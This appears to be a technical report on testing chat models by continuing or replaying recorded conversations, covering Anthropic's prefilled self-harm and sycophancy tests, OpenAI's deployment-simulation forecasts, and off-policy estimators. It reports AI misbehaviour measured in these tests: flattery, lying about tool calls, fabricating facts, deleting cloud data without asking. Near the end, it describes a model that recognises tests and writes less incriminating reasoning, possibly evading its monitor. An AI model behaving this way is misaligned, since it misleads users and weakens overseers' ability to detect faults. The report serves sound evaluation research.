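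Now suppose that a mistake does affect what follows. The test contains no histories with mistakes in them, so its results put no limit on how badly the model does after one. In the worst case it gets every remaining turn wrong. A first mistake at turn t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total, counting itself, and that is never more than T. So

expected mistakes ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = εT²

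The last step uses the fact that the ε_t add up to εT. With an error rate of 0.02 and ten turns, εT is 0.2 and εT² is 2. A model's accuracy could therefore fall from 98% on correct histories to as low as 80% when it continues from its own replies.

Only an odd model would reach this worst case. It would need a 20% chance of a mistake on the first turn and no chance of a first mistake later, and after a mistake on the first turn it would have to get every later turn wrong. If the model has a 2% chance of a first mistake at each turn and still never recovers, the expected number of mistakes is about 1.04. If it always recovers immediately, perhaps because the user points out the mistake, the expected number is back to 0.2.

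In the original argument, any departure from the expert's action also counts as a mistake. That is too strict for conversations, where "Which city?" may be as good a question as "For how many?" The bound still shows that high accuracy on correct histories doesn't guarantee high accuracy in use. Those histories don't show how well a model does after an error, which a test can measure only if it includes errors.

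*Ditch the Gold Standard* (2022) studied this problem in conversational question answering, where a user asks a series of questions about a text and later questions often depend on earlier answers. The usual test gave a system human-written "gold" answers in place of its own earlier ones. The researchers had people question four systems live and judge the answers. These conversations differed considerably from the recorded ones between two people, and the systems ranked differently under human judgement than in the test with gold answers.

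Putting the system's own answers into the history while keeping the recorded questions is replay, so it brings back the mismatches between questions and answers. The size of the disagreement may be different for current models, because the systems of 2022 were far weaker and made more mistakes that could leave later questions ill-fitting, but evaluators still have to choose between an artificial history and questions that may not fit.

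### Testing recovery from bad replies

A borrowed history is the right tool for testing how a model behaves after a conversation has gone wrong. A good model might rarely get into that situation by itself, so waiting for examples would take a long time.

In December 2025 Anthropic described a test of this kind that used real conversations in which users had expressed struggles with suicide or self-harm. The users had shared these conversations through the feedback button in Claude's app. A newer model had to continue from the replies of older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly. Anthropic calls this *prefilling* and considers it harder than a normal test, because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

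Anthropic also has an ordinary multi-turn test, in which another Claude model simulates the user. The table gives the share of appropriate responses in each test.

| Model | Continuing older models' conversations | Ordinary multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 56% |

The two tests use different conversations, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the borrowed history. For the two newer models, the differences are also small compared with the margin of error on the ordinary test, which is 10 points for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 4.5. But the gap between the best and worst models is wider on the prefilled conversations, at 55 points instead of 30. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in more than half of the conversations it had conducted from the start, but in only about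 a third of those it took over.

Anthropic points out that the prefilled test doesn't measure how likely a model is to respond well from the beginning. A simple calculation shows why that matters. If a model lets a share d of sensitive conversations go wrong and then recovers in a share r of those, the share that stays wrong is

d × (1 − r)

The prefilled test estimates how often a model recovers after a conversation has gone wrong, but not how often its own conversations go wrong. Suppose one model lets 1% of conversations go wrong and recovers in 36% of those, leaving 0.64% of all conversations unrecovered. Another lets 10% go wrong and recovers in 91% of those, leaving 0.9%. The second model is far better at recovering but does worse overall. The recovery estimate is also indirect, because it comes from the failures of older models, and a new model may fail in other ways.

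Anthropic's findings on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, show how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. In simulated audits, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, and another grades the transcript. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower (better) than Opus 4.1. When the same three models had to continue older conversations, Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in only 10%.

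Anthropic attributes the difference to training. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes to a degree that users may find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A model can avoid flattery in its own conversations and still continue a flattering tone set by another model's replies. The percentages are harder to interpret than those for self-harm because Anthropic didn't select these conversations for inappropriate replies, so some may have needed little correction.

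### Newer figures

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) repeats the self-harm test. Opus 4.6 had the best result, but it was within the margin of error of Opus 4.5's. The two models also didn't differ clearly on the ordinary multi-turn test, where Opus 4.6 scored 82% and Opus 4.5 scored 86%. Anthropic also explains that the 70% it first published for Opus 4.5 on the prefilled test came from an earlier version of the model, and that it later corrected the figure. The two versions of Opus 4.5 were therefore 21 points apart, more than the 18 points between the final version and Sonnet 4.5.

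For its later models, Anthropic has emphasized live tests. The self-harm section of the Claude Opus 4.8 card gives results for single messages and for conversations with a simulated user, but none for prefilled conversations. The same is true of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the live test, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of conversations without a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before the conversation) and in 94% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app. The 60% doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is worse than Opus 4.5, which scored 86%, because Anthropic updates these tests between releases and warns that older models' results change as well.

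Another design combines borrowed replies with live interaction. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic had the auditing model insert harmful turns into the conversation as though Sonnet 4.6 had written them, then measured how Sonnet 4.6 behaved afterwards. The tester can choose how bad the inserted replies are, and the auditing model can react to what the tested model writes next, so the test can follow a recovery over several turns instead of scoring one reply. But the inserted turns may be ones the tested model would never write.

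OpenAI also uses seeded conversations and has compared them with live traffic. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes its offline tests for sensitive topics as typically very long conversations in which past models have already behaved badly. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and regards them as close to a worst case. It also measured how often the new models gave real users undesired responses when it tried them on part of its traffic.

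The table shows how each new model compared with its immediate predecessor.

| Topic and model | Seeded conversations | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |

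The two methods give opposite directions of change in two of the four comparisons. One of these live results is too uncertain to be strong evidence. The other, for GPT-5.1 Thinking and emotional reliance (an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot), is the only live result that OpenAI reports with high confidence. The model may have become better at keeping conversations out of a bad state but slightly worse at recovering from one, which would lower both d and r. Live users can also change what they write in response to a new model, which isn't possible in a recorded conversation. OpenAI's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

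## Replaying real traffic to forecast behaviour

A company about to replace one model with another already has many real conversations that the new model can continue. OpenAI does this to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compares such forecasts with how the models behaved in real use. Its results are the strongest case for fixed user turns.

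OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation and describes it as replaying old conversations. In this report's terms, it is resampling, because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation.

Ordinary safety tests are poorly suited to forecasting because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. A model that gives an unsafe reply to 5% of hard prompts might do so in one in a thousand real conversations, or one in a million.

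### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the new model X and the one already in use Y. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user turns at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that turn and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
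4. Add anything new to the list of tracked behaviours, fix a grader prompt for each one, and count how often it occurs.
5. After release, run the same graders on X's real traffic and compare.

Uniform sampling in the first step allows a count to serve as a forecast. A request for a recipe has the same chance of selection as a request for help with a crime, so each kind of request makes up about the same share of the sample as of real use.

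For a behaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of replies that show c when model X continues conversation prefixes taken from model Y's traffic, and r_c(X) is the share in X's own real traffic. So r_c(5.4 → 5.2) is a forecast for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2, and r_c(5.4) is the rate the forecast should match.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

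They tracked 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were types of content OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
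|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best for lying about tools, where the forecast was within 5% of the outcome even though the rate more than tripled between the two models. But calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as forecast.

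Williams and colleagues measure such errors by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller, so a forecast of either double or half the true rate has an error of 2×. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of 1.5× across the forecasts.

For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The main comparison is between the simulation and OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine types of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. The real rate changed by at least 1.5× in 13 of them. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did in 7.

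Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concern extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, replayed traffic scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. The misses show a weakness of using a small set of hard prompts, but the difference between the methods rests on few cases. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replayed traffic scored 20 and the challenging prompts 16.

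Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of behaviour and release. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

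Reusing the old rates is a harder baseline to beat. The researchers had registered a test of this in advance, which scores each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed count. For a forecast p and an observed rate q, the loss per reply is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and it is lowest when p equals q. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so there was no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change.

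This loss gives common behaviours more weight. A 2× error adds about a hundred times as much to the loss at 300 cases per 100,000 as at 3. The average therefore depends mostly on three behaviours: lying about tools, where the simulation did much better than the old rate, and fabricated facts and calculator hacking, where it did much worse.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation's estimate was closer than the old rate to the rate after release for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5×, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, the first group is defined by the old rate being wrong by at least 1.5×, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours will be in it. The split does show that the simulation detects real changes, though it also adds errors where little has changed.

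The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. They had also replaced their original forecasts after the release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts were not significantly more accurate than the challenging prompts (p = 0.13), even though the uncorrected baseline was weaker.

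The audit for new faults has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed it before release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new faults occurring in more than about one reply in 35,000, but only by assuming that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

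### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. This gives r(5.4 → 5.4), and the error of the full forecast is then a product:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

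In the first bracket, the same model writes replies in the same environment, and only the source of the prefixes changes. In the second, the prefixes on both sides come from GPT-5.4's own traffic, so any difference is due to the environment. The two errors can cancel. If old prefixes halve a rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast equals the true rate despite both errors.

The environment caused the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5×. The full error for calculator hacking was 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected it.

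The 2.5× prefix error includes both the bias from borrowed histories and any change in what users ask for. So for these behaviours, borrowed histories distorted the average rate by at most a factor of about 2.5, unless a change in users' requests offset some of the distortion. With an error of that size, replay can detect a tenfold increase in a behaviour's rate but not a 50% increase.

However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and people probably used them in similar ways. The researchers warn against assuming the same robustness when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Users would then start kinds of conversations that don't appear in the old traffic.

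Newer prefixes may reduce this error. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI changed its system prompts during the long periods the researchers sampled from, which could explain some of this variation. The researchers now think that sampling from the most recent weeks might have been better.

### One reply per conversation

The simulation ends after the new model's reply, so it can't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues call it a single-turn approximation. They say simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but give no details or figures. Environment errors as large as those in the main study could also have hidden a modest improvement.

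Old prefixes plausibly have little effect on average rates because most flagged replies may come early in a conversation. A reply to the first message has no borrowed assistant replies before it, and a reply to the second has only one. Errors in long conversations would then hardly affect the total. This is an inference, since the study doesn't break down its results by conversation length.

Suppose that a share w of the flagged replies in the simulation come from long conversations, and that the new model would misbehave k times as often there if it had conducted those conversations itself. The true rate is then the forecast multiplied by

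1 − w + wk

With w = 0.05 and k = 5, the true rate is 1.2 times the forecast, a smaller error than the median in the study. With w = 0.8, it is 4.2 times the forecast. The method could therefore badly underestimate a behaviour that develops mainly over long conversations, even though it works well for most others.

Emotional reliance might be such a behaviour. It was three times as common in GPT-5.4 as forecast. But the environment must have contributed to that error too, since old prefixes alone never caused an error above about 2.5×. OpenAI also tests this behaviour with simulated users who respond to the model.

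OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. The researchers suggest sampling risky prefixes more often and correcting the estimate for this, but that doesn't help if the failure occurs only in a kind of conversation that the old traffic doesn't contain.

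### A public substitute for private traffic

Only OpenAI can run this test on ChatGPT's private traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

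Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for those from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly picked which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is useful to an outsider with no other evidence, but too low to decide a close comparison.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat rates correlated with real rates at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished the work.

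The shortness of the conversations probably explains much of this. About 67% of the sample had no more than two user turns, and in 3% the user only said hello. Because the conversations contain so little history, WildChat avoids most problems with borrowed histories, but its results provide almost no evidence about long conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that conducts invented multi-turn conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

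Single replies to old, mostly harmless prompts thus ranked the models in almost the same order as long adversarial conversations did. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat prompts may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in serious cases, or Petri's overall score could depend largely on ordinary faults such as hallucination and giving in too easily. If the second is right, the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. Similar rankings also don't show that the rates are similar, because the order would stay the same if every model misbehaved twice as often in long conversations.

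### Agents and their tools

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, often hundreds of times in one task. A single resampled reply may contain many such actions, and each needs a result. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, but recorded tool results no longer apply once the new model does something different.

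Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulator could consult:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the recorded result when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
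- read-only versions of network services

To check realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and simulated endings of a conversation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A perfect simulation would score 50%. The second result shows only that one model with one prompt couldn't tell the endings apart, not that the tested model behaves as it would in real use. When GPT-5.4 continued its own Codex conversations, its misbehaviour rates were similar to those in the real traffic, which is more direct evidence of realism.

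In these tests the user's turns stay fixed while the tools respond to the model. This removes much of the mismatch in agentic tasks, where most of what the model reads may come from tools rather than the user. It doesn't help when the model stops to ask the user a question, because the simulation ends there.

### Use in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI first published forecasts of this kind, as a pilot, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It used them mainly to check for large increases in misbehaviour, and warned that the rates covered the model alone, without ChatGPT's other safeguards. The card forecast 46.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 63.4, and their revised forecast of 36.5 was further off than the original. This comparison is only approximate, because the graders may have changed in between.

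OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still calls the method experimental and notes that some estimates had significant biases. It was the first of these cards to include simulated Codex tasks. In those tasks, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely in minor ways.

By the GPT-5.6 card in July, OpenAI had changed the comparison. Instead of comparing the forecast for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5's real rate, it compared two simulations:

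r(5.6 Sol → 5.5) / r(5.5 → 5.5)

If the test environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels in their ratio. But GPT-5.5 continues its own conversations here while GPT-5.6 Sol continues another model's, so any effect of that difference remains. The environment had also improved, with a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour.

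OpenAI forecast about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5. Two changes were statistically significant by OpenAI's test: a 40% rise in sexual content and a roughly 40% fall in harmful replies about mental health. The threshold was lenient, at 0.1 with no correction for the number of comparisons, so about one comparison in ten would pass by chance.

Checking forecasts after release most clearly distinguishes this method from an ordinary benchmark, but OpenAI couldn't do this for GPT-5.5. It had changed the pipeline so much in the meantime that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It did make a rough check for internal coding work. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff's real use of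 the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the same test on 54,218 Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for such serious actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large, but the models might have behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

### Whether models recognise the test

Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures: whether another copy of the model, when asked, classified a conversation as a test; whether the model's reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment; and whether it reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The last column gives the range for two groups of conventional alignment tests.

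| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% |

The simulation is far closer to real traffic than to the alignment tests on every measure. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, made many of the conventional tests recognisable as tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in this experiment. To forecast a new model's behaviour, evaluators have it continue conversations that contain another model's replies, and the experiment can't show whether a model detects that.

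The results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several other models produced that traffic, so Astra's rate might also be higher than theirs in real use. OpenAI gives more weight to its realism check, in which a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. It also reports almost identical metagaming rates in simulation and production.

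When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this filter catches only awareness that a model writes down, and OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor that assigns the flags relies on the same reasoning, so Astra could have fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour is harder to detect.

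## Repairing a recorded conversation

Resampling avoids mismatches by stopping after one reply. A tester who wants a longer exchange from recorded data has to deal with user turns that no longer fit. Older solutions leave the recordings unedited but discard some or weight some more heavily. Other methods change the user's turns or replace the end of the conversation.

### Keeping only the matches

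Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested systems that choose which article to feature on Yahoo's front page. For each visit, the log contained the visitor's characteristics, the article displayed, and whether the visitor clicked on it. The log couldn't show whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different article.

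Li and colleagues' program goes through the log one visit at a time and has the new system choose an article. If the system chooses the article the visitor saw, the program keeps the visit, records whether the visitor clicked, and lets the system learn from it. Otherwise it skips the visit. The estimate is the click rate over the visits it keeps. They call this "replay", but it differs from replay as defined here because the program drops a mismatched record instead of sending it.

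The estimate is unbiased (right on average) if visits are independent and the old system picked uniformly at random from K articles. Every visit then has the same 1/K chance of being kept, so the kept visits are a fair sample of those the new system would have faced. Yahoo had set aside some traffic for random articles. With about 20 articles available at a time, roughly 2 million of the 40 million logged events should be kept. The daily click rates estimated this way were very close to those of a system that served real visitors over the same ten days. Without random choices, the estimate may be biased. If the old system had shown football stories only to football fans, the log would contain no evidence of how anyone else responds to them.

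*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) argues that the method is far from unbiased for news, even with random choices. An article stays live for a few hours to two days, and its click rate falls during that time. A system that learns from only one visit in twenty gets much less experience before the article disappears than it would in real use. This matters less for a language model that doesn't learn between conversations.

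The bigger problem for conversations is that every assistant reply before the last user turn must match for the conversation to be usable up to that turn. With 20 possible replies per turn and three replies to match, one conversation in 8,000 is usable. Matches are far rarer with free text. Suppose each reply has 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and the new model picks the recorded token 80% of the time. It reproduces a whole reply with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about once in 70,000 attempts, and three in a row about once in 340 trillion.

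A tester can instead accept any reply of the same type as the recorded one, where types include clarifying questions and refusals. This keeps more conversations, but the next user turn may not fit the new reply. For example, "Which city?" and "For how many?" are both clarifying questions, but "six" answers only the second. Even this rule would reject many conversations, since Tang and colleagues had to force the type of 16.4–20.2% of replies.

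A stricter method keeps a new reply only if it matches the original in meaning. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric model, describes using this method for training data. A model writes a new version of each assistant reply, including a record of its reasoning, without seeing the original. A judge model rejects the new reply if it disagrees with the original answer, because later turns build on that answer. In an evaluation, the same filter would remove the replies in which the new model differs from the old one, which are usually the ones the tester wants to learn about.

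### Weighting whole conversations

Importance weighting keeps every recorded conversation but counts it more or less according to how likely the new model was to write its assistant replies. With qₜ for the user's turn, rₜ for the reply and hₜ for the history up to and including qₜ, the probability of a whole conversation with model π is

P_π = Πₜ P(qₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) · π(rₜ | hₜ)

The user's part is the same for both models, because the user responds to the text regardless of which model wrote it. It therefore cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

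W = P_new / P_old = Πₜ π_new(rₜ | hₜ) / π_old(rₜ | hₜ)

The estimate for the new model is the average of W × score over the recorded conversations. The estimate is unbiased because P_old × W equals P_new for every possible conversation. The tester needs both models' probabilities for every reply, but doesn't need a model of the user. The old model must also have had some chance of writing anything the new one might write.

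The difficulty is variance. Suppose that at each turn the old model asks one of two questions with equal probability, while the new model asks them 85% and 15% of the time. The weight for that turn is 1.7 or 0.3. Its average is 1, and the average of its square is 1.49. If the turns are independent, the averages multiply, so for ten turns

E[W²] = 1.49¹⁰ ≈ 53.9

Since E[W] is 1, the variance of W is 52.9. As a rough rule, N weighted conversations give as much information as N / E[W²] conversations with the new model. A thousand recordings are therefore worth about 19 conversations with the new model, because the average is dominated by the few recordings in which the old model happened to behave like the new one. With 20 turns, a thousand recordings give less information than one conversation with the new model.

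Real differences between language models are much larger than in this example. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the weights ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four agent benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks in a text game. The researchers created agents of different quality by replacing between none and all of an agent's actions with random ones, then tested whether each estimator could rank them correctly. Importance weighting had an average rank correlation of −0.61 with the true order. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a standard remedy, raised this to +0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute the positive values to computer rounding of extremely small weights.

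Weighting broad choices instead of exact wording keeps the weights from becoming too large. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) weights only the assistant's choice of tool and style, using classifiers to estimate how often the logged assistant made each choice. The researchers cap the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. Each weight covers a single turn, so they don't claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. As with loose matching, this method treats two replies with the same tool and style as the same, even if a user would answer them differently.

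### ENIGMA and later estimators

Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, avoid multiplying weights across turns. Their method, ENIGMA, learns a single ratio for each pair of a history h and a reply r:

ζ(h, r) = frequency of (h, r) with the new system / frequency of (h, r) in the log

To learn ζ, the program has the new system reply to each logged history, though no user ever sees these replies. It then adjusts ζ until the frequencies are consistent, so that each situation occurs as often as earlier situations lead to it under the new system. The network that computes ζ starts from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on ordinary text, which helps it treat similar exchanges alike. If gᵢ is the rating a person gave at the end of conversation i, the estimate is

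Σ ζᵢ gᵢ / Σ ζᵢ

ENIGMA needs neither a simulated user nor the old systems' probabilities. Jiang and colleagues call it "model-free" because it contains no model of the user.

ENIGMA was tested on 24 systems that sell flight tickets, each of which had 100 conversations with people. To estimate each system's score, ENIGMA used only the conversations of the other 23. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the real scores, compared with 0.73 for tests with a simulated customer. Among the better systems, the correlations were 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the simulated customer.

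On 29 chit-chat systems, ENIGMA's average correlation was 0.97, but it fell to 0.65 when the researchers removed logs from systems similar to the one under test. They had collected those logs because no estimator works well when the logged behaviour differs too much from the new system's. A company testing a new frontier model on its predecessor's logs may be closer to the condition without similar logs.

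ENIGMA predates today's chat models, and the newer methods cover only parts of the problem. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, estimate the quality of single replies from human ratings of an older model. Judge models score the new model's replies, and the researchers correct the average using the judges' errors on the older model's replies:

estimate = average judge score on new replies + Σ wᵢ (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

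The method gives larger weights wᵢ to old replies that are closer in meaning to the new ones, so it needs no probabilities from either model. With GPT-4 as the new model and votes from Chatbot Arena, the average error in the estimated win rate was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for a method that used probability ratios with the same judges. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations for future work. Similarity of meaning may be a poor guide there, since Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only by a negation can seem similar but lead to very different next steps. "I've booked the table" and "I haven't booked the table" are an example.

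Liu and colleagues' own method handles several turns by training a program on the logs to generate what the agent would see next. Its rank correlation averaged 0.82 and was positive in all six of their comparisons. But five of these ranked only five versions of one agent with different amounts of random action, and one had a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.00. The agents also interacted with websites, text games and search tools instead of people. The method lacks ENIGMA's main advantage, because the environment it generates is a simulation that can be wrong.

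### Rewriting the user's turn

Rewriting changes a recorded user turn to fit the new model's reply while keeping its information. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) tried this on conversational question answering in *Ditch the Gold Standard*. They examined 100 conversations with the best of their four systems and found that 23% of the recorded questions stopped working once the system's own answers replaced the human ones. Of these, 44% had a missing referent, 39% no longer fitted the conversation, and 17% now had a different correct answer. The system wasn't always at fault, since 37% of the missing referents followed an answer to an open question that was correct but different from the human one.

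Their program repairs only missing referents. It uses software to work out what words such as "it" refer to in each question, once with the recorded answers before the question and once with the system's. If the results differ, the program replaces the word with the name from the recording. Its precision and recall were both 72%, so 28% of the questions it flagged needed no repair, and it missed 28% of the questions that needed one.

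The researchers then checked, text by text, whether each automatic test picked the same winner between two systems as human judges did. Rewriting matched the judges' choices more often than plain replay for most pairs of systems, but always less than 70% of the time. Questions that people had rewritten to stand alone did worse in most comparisons because they were longer and added information.

A rewritten turn can also give away an answer. In one conversation, the user asks for a band's first song, the system replies that it can't answer, and the next recorded question is "How did it fare?" Replacing "it" with the song's name gives the system the answer it failed to find.

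A current language model could repair more than pronouns, but someone would have to check that it adds no facts. *TurnWise* (2026) describes similar checking. While building their benchmark, the researchers inspected by hand 64 turns that GPT-4.1 had flagged for quality, rewrote 22 and removed 39. They had to do this only once, but each newly tested model can create new mismatches with the recorded user turns, and those repairs would need checking too.

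### Scripts with conditions

A conditional script contains several possible user turns and rules for choosing between them. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) uses a very simple one. After a wrong answer, the script sends a fixed message asking the model to rethink, and it stops after a correct answer or ten turns. The script only works for tasks with checkable answers, and its message doesn't explain what was wrong.

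Writing out every branch soon becomes impractical. If the author distinguishes b types of reply and the conversation has n user turns, the script needs

1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹

user turns. With three types of reply, that is 40 for a four-turn conversation and 29,524 for a ten-turn one. Authors can avoid this by writing rules that work at any point, such as "If the model asks for a fact on the list, supply it." Chen and colleagues use fixed rules to choose the user's next move, such as correcting the assistant or supplying missing information, while language models interpret the reply and word the user's turn. Releasing facts through plain templates instead made their test easier.

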